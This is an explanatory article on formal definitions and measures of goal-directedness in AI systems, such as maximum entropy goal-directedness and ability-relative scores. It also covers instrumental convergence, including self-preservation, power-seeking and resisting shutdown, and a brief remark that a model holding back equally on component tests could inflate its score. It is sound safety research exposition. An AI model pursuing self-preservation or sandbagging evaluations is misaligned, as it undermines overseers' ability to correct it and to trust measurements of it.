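# Goal-directedness in AI systems: formal definitions and whether it can be removed

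## What goal-directedness is, and how it differs from optimisation and competence

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Psychologists use the idea to separate deliberate action from reflex and habit. In artificial intelligence (AI), it matters because a system that pursues an outcome may find ways to achieve it that its builders never considered, which makes the system more useful but also harder to control. Researchers disagree about how to measure goal-directedness, whether it belongs to a system's behaviour or its inner workings, and whether a very capable system could lack it.

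An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of outcomes, and most accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a scale from a thermostat, through a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, to a human who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades. What exactly increases along that scale is an open question.

### The basic vocabulary

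*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees which side it is on before moving.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action in each situation. Suppose this mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the policy's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that moved at random would average 0, and one that always went towards the cheese would average 1.

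Problems with several steps need a model of how one situation leads to the next. A *Markov decision process* models this with states (where the mouse and the cheese are), actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. If the mouse cannot see the state and can only smell which way the cheese lies, the process is partially observable.

*Reward* is the number a training process gives a system for its behaviour, for instance 1 each time a simulated mouse reaches the cheese. The *objective* is the quantity that a search or training process works to increase, in this case average total reward. The mouse's own utility function, if it has one, need not match the reward, which the trainer sets. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every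 door happens to be red. An agent that aims to reach doors and one that aims to reach red things would earn the same reward throughout training, and would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors. Levine notes that agents trained on a reward often do not adopt it as their effective utility function, especially in conditions unlike those of training.

### Three claims about optimisation

An engineer who says that a system "optimises" something may mean that optimisation produced the system, that the system itself optimises, or only that describing it as an optimiser helps predict what it does. These claims are easy to confuse.

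Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to distinguish being optimised from optimising. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched through possible tools and found one that worked, but the cap itself does no searching. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, so behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is an optimiser.

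Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push. A growing tree also qualifies, although it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, but a network that recognises faces in images does not. The ball therefore meets Flint's definition but not Hubinger's. According to *Defining optimization*, agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies such concepts mathematically, has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

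The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic statement of the claim about useful description. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants.

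For Dennett, having beliefs and desires consists only in being reliably predictable in this way. This seems far too generous, since a lectern could then count as a rational agent that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and therefore keeps still. Dennett replies that attributing this desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would do nothing. His view also doesn't make goals a matter of taste, because whether the stance predicts well is an objective fact, even though anyone may choose whether to adopt it.

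### Four cases

Engineers designed the thermostat, so a sort of optimisation produced it, but it performs no search. The intentional stance can predict its behaviour (it will switch off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough), but Dennett concedes that an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need the stance. Levine proposes a harsher test, which is to wire the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the device then lowers it further. The thermostat therefore steers towards its set temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same.

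Nobody designed river networks, and no selection process bred them. Yet Strong and Mudd (2022), in *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks*, predicted the shapes of river junctions by assuming that networks minimise the energy that water spends flowing through them. The theory predicts that tributaries meet at wider angles in humid climates than in dry ones. This pattern held across the 15.9 million junctions they analysed, although the theory did not explain why small tributaries tend to join large rivers on the outside of bends. Describing a system as minimising something can therefore yield precise, successful predictions even when the system has no goal in any ordinary sense. Such success is weak evidence of agency unless the description predicts better than a mechanical account, and here there is a mechanical account, in which water erodes the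 land along the steepest path.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, trained on games of self-play, with a program that searches ahead through possible moves. The engine as a whole was produced by optimisation, it searches, and the most practical way to predict what it does is to assume it will try to win.

The network without the search program is a harder case. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified 8,648 puzzle positions in which the network's middle layers find the winning move and later layers override it, usually in favour of a quieter move. In 97% of these positions, the network's own estimate of its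 winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. Shifting the network's activations away from its preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Finding look-ahead inside a system therefore does not establish that the look-ahead determines what the system does.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training reduces its average error in predicting the next word or word-fragment, so the model is a product of optimisation. It is less clear whether such models optimise anything themselves, but rhyming couplets offer a small test. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of implicit planning in 23 open-weight language models: a representation of the coming rhyme forms at the end of a couplet's first line, and the words in between lead up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could also read the coming rhyme from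 the larger models' activations at the line break. They then swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected the ending only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of completions. The other models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the rhyme word itself. A network can therefore contain information about upcoming text without using it at that point. A rhyme is also a target within the text, so these results leave open whether a model favours any outcome in the world.

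### Tests for a definition

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues construct one by assigning 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, which makes even a brick a perfect optimiser. A definition of goal-directedness has to exclude such cases, and researchers who have tried to write one repeatedly propose the same five requirements.

- **Restricted goals.** Not every utility function can count as a goal, or the brick gets in.
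- **Explanation.** The more goal-directed a system is, the more a description in terms of goals should improve on a mechanical one, in accuracy or in economy.
- **Generalisation.** A goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change. The rewired thermostat fails.
- **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems take account of more distant consequences. This requirement comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the worry is long-term plans. Psychologists happily call an animal's reach for nearby food goal-directed.
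- **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, since a bad chess player is trying to win as much as a good one. But it should pursue the goal more efficiently as goal-directedness rises.

These requirements describe what people already mean by "goal-directedness", and some researchers object to starting there. They would instead look for a definition under which the arguments about AI risk hold, and would consider it good news if no such definition exists.

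The requirement about competence causes the most trouble in practice, because an observer sees only success and failure. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not the absence of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore score a system against what it could have achieved with the abilities it has:

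GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the best result possible at its level of ability. Suppose two mice both reach the cheese 80% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.6. The first has a poor nose, which picks the right side four times in five, and always follows it. This mouse scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, which is full goal-directedness. The second always knows where the cheese is but wanders off one time in five, so it scores only 0.6 / 1 = 0.6.

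When Everitt and colleagues applied the measure to language models in March and April 2025, most scored below 1. Models that could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task took fewer measurements when estimating height was one step in building a tower. Those models are now old, and the finding may not hold for current ones. The method also requires tasks that split cleanly into separately testable skills, and many real tasks don't. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

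### Why some researchers want goals removed

Many different goals give a system reason to pursue the same few subgoals. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, and the same is true of nearly any other task. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits this idea, *instrumental convergence*, chiefly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Commonly listed instrumental subgoals include self-preservation, acquiring resources and information, improving cognition, and protecting current goals from change.

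*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reconstructs a mathematical result by Alex Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Shutting down ranks last under most reward functions, in a precise sense of "most", because shutdown leads only to itself and so closes off every other option. This result does not show that such agents would endanger humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

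The informal argument also has a gap between its premise, that self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals, and its conclusion, that agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them together. For example, an assistant that wants to finish a report and also wants to stop when its user says so has reasons both for and against self-preservation. The argument gives grounds for concern about systems with strong, simple, long-range goals, but much weaker grounds for concern about other systems.

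Some researchers want to avoid the problem by building deliberately non-agentic systems. MacDermott and colleagues name Dennett and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among them. Bengio's proposal, the Scientist AI, is a predictor designed to have no goals.

### What "removing the goal" can mean

The phrase covers three different changes, and each can occur without the others.

A *search* can lose its fixed target. Suppose a programmer breeds simulated mice, at first keeping those that end up nearest the cheese, and later keeping any that behave differently from earlier mice. After that change, one of the mice kept may still head for cheese in every maze it enters, and each mouse may still learn during its life from a reward for eating.

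A *learner* can be trained without an external reward. Instead of rewarding the mouse for getting cheese, training can reward it for something computed from its own experience, such as surprise. Training still optimises a fixed measure, and the mouse may well come to prefer unfamiliar rooms to familiar ones.

A system can be trained towards a fixed target, or with an external reward, without having any preference of its own over outcomes. For example, a text predictor is trained to reduce its prediction error, and a mouse trained with rewards may learn only a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese. Whether that reflex counts as a preference depends on the definition. It does not under Hubinger's, because the mouse does no internal search, but it may under Dennett's, if attributing a desire for cheese to the mouse predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

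The worry about instrumental subgoals is only about a system's own preferences. Experiments that drop a search target or an external reward test something else, so their success is not yet evidence that a system without preferences would be capable.

Two abilities are at stake when an objective goes. *Exploration* means choosing actions for what they reveal, beyond the payoff that present knowledge leads one to expect. An ordinary utility maximiser values information only as a means to its ends. Levine contrasts it with an "active predictor", a model from neuroscience that favours policies with a low value of

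(expected surprise, measured against a goal) − (expected information gained)

and so values learning directly. Replace the goal in that formula with the agent's own predictions, drop the information term, and the best policy is to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. An agent can explore without an external reward, but something in its design has to favour learning.

*Creativity*, on the standard definition, requires both novelty and value, which rules out random typing because it is worthless and a copied sonnet because it isn't new. Novelty is easy to measure without a target, by comparing the new thing with the old ones. Judging value requires a standard, and if the system that generates candidates has none, the standard has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a person who picks out the good results.

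## Definitions that fit a goal to behaviour

The most direct definition of goal-directedness is that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function, but this excludes nothing. The method that made a brick count as a perfect optimiser works for any policy. It uses a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the histories of observations and actions that the policy could produce, and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which counts as a perfect maximiser of twitching in exactly the way it does. A theorem showing that consistent agents maximise expected utility therefore does not yet show that they have goals in any useful sense.

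A useful definition has to measure how much of a system's behaviour a goal explains, as well as restrict which goals count. Requiring utility to depend only on outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, rules out the tailor-made function above, because that function depends on the system's own actions. But even under this restriction, every policy maximises a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value.

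### Goals and irrationality

Real agents make mistakes, so a definition has to allow for a system that pursues its goal badly. But then the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and incompetence.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and bias. An observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, so that p(R) = π.

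Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese. It may want cheese and plan well, hate cheese and have a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal, or want nothing and have a planner that sends it to the cheese whatever the reward. All three mice behave identically in every possible maze, so no further observation can tell them apart. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy π, because the planner could ignore the reward and return π.

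Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a pair's planner on its reward yields the policy π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The silly pairs come close to that minimum, because "ignore the reward and output π" and "reward whatever π does, and pick the most rewarded action" each add only a few instructions to a program for π. The cheese-hating mouse's pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

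The sensible pair is probably more complex than the silly ones. A description of a person's real preferences and biases would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step, the greater complexity of the sensible pair, but do not prove it. All their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

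Armstrong and Mindermann study how a machine might learn what humans want, but their result also affects attempts to measure goal-directedness. The twitching creature is perfectly rational if we pair it with a planner that takes the best immediate reward, but it has no goal at all if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards. Behaviour alone therefore determines neither a system's goal nor the degree to which the system pursues one. Yet people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and argue that people did not learn them from observation alone.

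Anyone who wants to measure goal-directedness from behaviour has to make such assumptions too. The proposals below differ mainly in which ones they make.

### A simplicity prior over goals

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn two of Dennett's stances into rival methods of predicting a system's behaviour. A *device* description maps what the system has seen and done directly to probabilities for its next action. An *agent* description gives the system a utility function and assumes that it usually chooses the best action for that function, with a fixed chance of error. This assumption rules out the planner that always chooses the worst action, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assumption of this kind is necessary.

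An observer then averages over all device descriptions, giving more weight to those that seem more likely in advance, to find the probability M_d that devices as a class would behave as the system did. The same calculation for agents gives M_g. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The weights favour simpler descriptions. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The twitching creature's utility function therefore gives little reason to call it goal-directed, because the function has to list the twitches, which takes about as many bits as a device description that lists them directly.

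Three of Dennett's examples show how the comparison works. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device means listing an enormous number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore count as an agent by this comparison, although it would fail a definition that requires internal search.

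To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent's goal could be any one of the four balloons, which the experiment weighted equally instead of using the full simplicity prior. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigned to the path, so a lower score means a better fit.

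| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

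The straight run to the balloon gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy run is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device was unlikely to reach it. The path that changes goal partway is classified as an agent's only if the model allows agents to change goals. When Orseau and colleagues required an agent to keep one goal, the agent score for that path worsened, rising to 92.1, and the path was classified as a device's.

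The wall-follower shows how much the result depends on which goals are listed. The experiment included only desires for balloons, so no agent description could predict the wall-follower's path well, even though one could easily say that it wants to avoid walls.

The full simplicity prior has a subtler difficulty. If the device descriptions include every possible program, they include programs that take a goal and plan for it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planning program, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could also penalise devices for computing time. But agent descriptions would not be penalised for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. The researchers propose to compensate with a heavier penalty on complex goals, though the observer cannot work out from the behaviour how heavy it should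 be. They accept this, and treat the result as one observer's subjective probability, given that observer's background knowledge.

### Sparse rewards

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more than others. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, build their definition on this difference. They imagine three ways to generate a policy in a given environment:

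- pick one at random from all possible policies;
- pick a random reward function that covers every state or transition, then pick a policy that is nearly optimal for it;
- do the same with a *sparse* reward function, which rewards only a few states or transitions.

The goal-directedness of a policy is how many times likelier it is under one of the later methods than under an earlier one. For random rewards against random policies,

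G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Large environments have too many reward functions to add up these probabilities directly, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability q of having come from a reward, Bayes' rule yields G = q / (1 − q). A policy with q = 0.8 scores 4, and one equally likely to have come from either method scores 1.

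Sparsity serves the same purpose as short descriptions do for Orseau and colleagues. A reward function that is nonzero in only three states is simpler than one that is nonzero in every state, and a function tailored to a policy by rewarding its every move is far from sparse. A sparse reward should also favour far-sighted policies, since an agent may have to cross many unrewarded states to reach a rewarded one.

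Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 small Markov decision processes with ten states and four actions each. Their classifier could partly separate policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Policies that moved through states with more exits scored higher, as expected if pursuing rewards usually means keeping options open.

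But with the features and architectures they had, the classifier could not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. This is a serious gap, because sparsity is supposed to rule out contrived goals. The approach also worked poorly in less structured environments, where optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so there was little difference for the classifier to detect.

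They had more success with the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on school maths problems, scoring the predictions for every token (a word or word-fragment) in some copies and for only one or ten random tokens in others. A classifier using the models' internal activations could then correctly rank copies trained on a different set of problems by how few tokens had been scored. This shows that the two kinds of training leave detectable traces, but it is weak evidence about goals, because all the copies learnt to predict text and scoring fewer tokens does not obviously give a model a target in the world.

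### Comparison with chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose MEG, which measures how much a suspected goal helps an observer predict a system's choices. Calculating it requires a model of how a system with that goal would behave at any level of competence. The calculation takes three steps, illustrated here with the mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes to it 80% of the time. As before, cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1.

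A mouse that reaches the cheese with probability p has an expected utility of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, every expected utility from −1 to 1 is attainable.

For each attainable utility, the method finds the policy with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so this is the most random policy that achieves the given utility. Choosing it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a utility of 0.6, the mouse has to reach the cheese 80% of the time on average. It could do this by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right, which gives an average entropy of 0.34 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Succeeding 80% of the time on both sides gives 0.50 nats, the highest possible for this utility, so that policy represents a utility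 of 0.6.

In a problem with one decision, the highest-entropy policies all have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the system sees, d is the action, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β says how strongly utility sways the choice. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. For this mouse the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)), so p = 0.8 corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

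**Measure the gain over a random guess.** The score is the average log-probability that the best of these policies gives to what the system actually does, minus the log-probability under uniform choice:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

where π′ ranges over the highest-entropy policies, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the system's real behaviour. The best predictor of the 80% mouse is the policy that also succeeds 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. If the observer had used the 90% policy instead, the gain would have been only 0.15, because it is too confident.

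A mouse that always reaches the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The mouse that reaches it 80% of the time gets 60% of the perfect mouse's expected utility but 28% of its MEG.

These scores can be read as evidence. Ten runs by the 80% mouse give, on average, 1.9 nats in favour of the cheese-seeking model over pure chance, or odds of about 7 to 1. Ten runs by the perfect mouse give odds of 1,024 to 1.

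When a system makes several decisions in a row, the observer adds up the scores for each decision. The observer works backwards from the last step to find each action's long-run value, allowing for later choices being imperfect too, and adjusts β until the model's expected utility matches the real system's.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of the score. One is that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged, because the set of highest-entropy policies stays the same. If β were instead fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would score as more goal-directed if cheese were worth 2 than if it were worth 1.

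They also show that MEG always lies between zero and the sum of log n over all the decisions. It can't go below zero because the uniform policy is always among the candidates. It reaches the upper limit when the system follows the only optimal policy, so bigger problems allow higher scores.

Finally, a system scores zero for any utility that it cannot affect, because all policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one.

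Because the first property allows multiplication by −1, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 with respect to *wanting* cheese. This is the cheese-hater from Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give worse-than-random behaviour a negative sign, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The unsigned version makes most sense as a measure of whether the mouse's success or failure with the cheese is an accident, since it does not show which outcome the mouse prefers.

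#### Unknown goals

Often nobody knows what a system might be pursuing. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on certain target variables. The triviality problem could return here, because if the targets are the system's own actions and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the targets. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

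The score depends heavily on the choice of target. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 with respect to the cheese and 0.69 with respect to where it ends up.

An experiment in a small grid shows the same effect. An agent had to cross from one corner to another past a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. When the agent replaced 10% of its best moves with random ones, it scored 2.4 for the environment's actual reward, but 26.1 for the best utility function that a neural network could find. In another test, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal agents and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier goal is less impressive to reach. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed around 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the goal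 of reaching only those squares.

Another theorem shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high with respect to tomorrow's state as with respect to next week's. An observer who measures the right variables should therefore be able to detect signs of long-range goals in the near future.

### Performance relative to ability

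MEG does not distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues separate them by dividing a system's gain over chance, R − R₀, by the gain its abilities would allow, R* − R₀. A score of 0 means the system performs at chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its abilities. A negative score means it performs worse than chance, so this measure, unlike MEG, reveals when a system works against its goal. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated its abilities.

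The hard part is finding R*. Everitt and colleagues find it by breaking tasks into parts. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It may measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 builders that make errors of this size and stack the two blocks that seem tallest. R* is the average height of the simulated towers.

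Three more tasks use the same simulated world, Blocksworld, with three, four or five blocks. In one, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. In another, it must also build the towers, while one action in five fails at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

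Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1. Both seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the two tasks that required measuring, although the gap was within the margin of error. Several models scored 1 when they only had to think of a good arrangement.

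The shortfall came mostly from measuring too little. On the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. The length of the conversation was not the main cause, since the Gemini models generally did better than on the whole task when the researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single conversation.

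The scores also differed from success on the task. No model built the planned towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others at the full task.

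Everitt and colleagues tested whether encouragement helps by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the tower task with measuring and telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its results and the second worsened them, especially with five blocks, but even with encouragement it performed far below its estimated ability. The models' ranking was fairly stable across the four tasks and roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence for a general trait, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

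The method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tests than on the large task. A model that held back equally on both would look less able than it is and could score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may skip measurements because it is pursuing that other goal well.

### Is there an objective measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of their examples are variations on the mouse example.

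If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, since any agent would be goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. MEG handles this case by giving every policy a score of zero. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours remain "equally" goal-directed. This is true, but it is not a problem for MEG, because a score of zero means there is no evidence of a goal.

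They add a version in which the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. All policies again have the same expected utility, so the score is zero unless the observer also counts the mouse's path as an outcome. The formula that Everitt and colleagues use gives no score here, because R* equals R₀ and the formula divides zero by zero.

The empty grid shows a limitation of MEG. A hungry mouse may search every corner for cheese that isn't there, and MEG will still score it zero for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues concede more generally that a low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong thing or looked in the wrong situation.

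Another objection concerns how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Any goal can be narrowed by adding a condition, such as being able to eat the cheese today, and one can then ask whether the mouse has the original goal or the narrower one. Sometimes an experiment can settle this. If the mouse ignores a fresh piece of cheese, "any cheese" predicts its behaviour badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes this approach, changing an agent's surroundings in controlled ways to see whether it still pursues the goal. The grid with the cliff also shows that MEG can distinguish a broad goal from a narrow one, since the narrow one predicted the agent's route better.

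Experiments cannot remove all the ambiguity, because an observer can test only a few of the endless conditions one could add. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that removing it gets much harder outside toy problems, where a goal such as "obtain the cheese" might include getting the legal right to it.

Their last main example has two mice in one grid. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they decide at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG assumes there are no loops. Game theory can analyse such situations, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and each mouse may have to reason about what the other thinks it will do.

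The loop partly comes from how they describe the case. If each mouse reacts to the other's *previous* move, the causes run forward in time and the loop disappears. An observer can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings. The resulting score is well defined but applies only to a mouse facing that companion, and may change if the companion learns. A quantity can still be objective even if it takes a lot of computation to work out.

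The objections show that a score depends on a model that the observer has to choose. For example, the mouse with a poor nose always follows the smell and is right 80% of the time. If the observer models the mouse as responding to the smell, it follows the best possible policy and its MEG is 0.69. If the observer models it as responding to the cheese's true position, its MEG is 0.19, even though its movements are the same.

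A measure of goal-directedness can still be objective even though it depends on researchers' choices, just as speed is real even though it is relative to a frame of reference. Once two researchers agree on the variables, the possible goals, the environment and how an imperfect agent behaves, the score doesn't depend on what either of them wants. Dennett defends the intentional stance in much the same way.

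The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, while no such rule converts a goal-directedness score from one model to another. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also suggests that behaviour alone will not identify the right model. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a system has no single score independent of the model used. They still accept the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, where researchers can look for signs such as persistence without attributing goals. This approach still requires someone to choose what to simulate and what to record.

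For AI safety, a score's dependence on a model matters most when the score is low. A high score is good evidence that a goal helps predict a system in the situations tested, if the researchers ruled out tailor-made goals. A low score shows only that the goals they thought of did not help much, so a system with a goal nobody thought of could also score low.

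## Definitions that look at causes and internal structure

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper argues that an observer has to consider what a system would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. Its example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water perfectly, although the rock has no such goal. If the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same.

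### A test by intervention

In the example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right without seeing the cheese. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter can change either probability, and a mouse that wants cheese should respond as follows.

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
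|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

The experimenter has to keep each change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. If a change happens only once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse's failure to adapt is no evidence that it lacks a goal.

Further experiments can show what the mouse is trying to achieve. Suppose the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter could also prevent the mouse's choice from affecting where it lands. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding because of what its choice could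 achieve.

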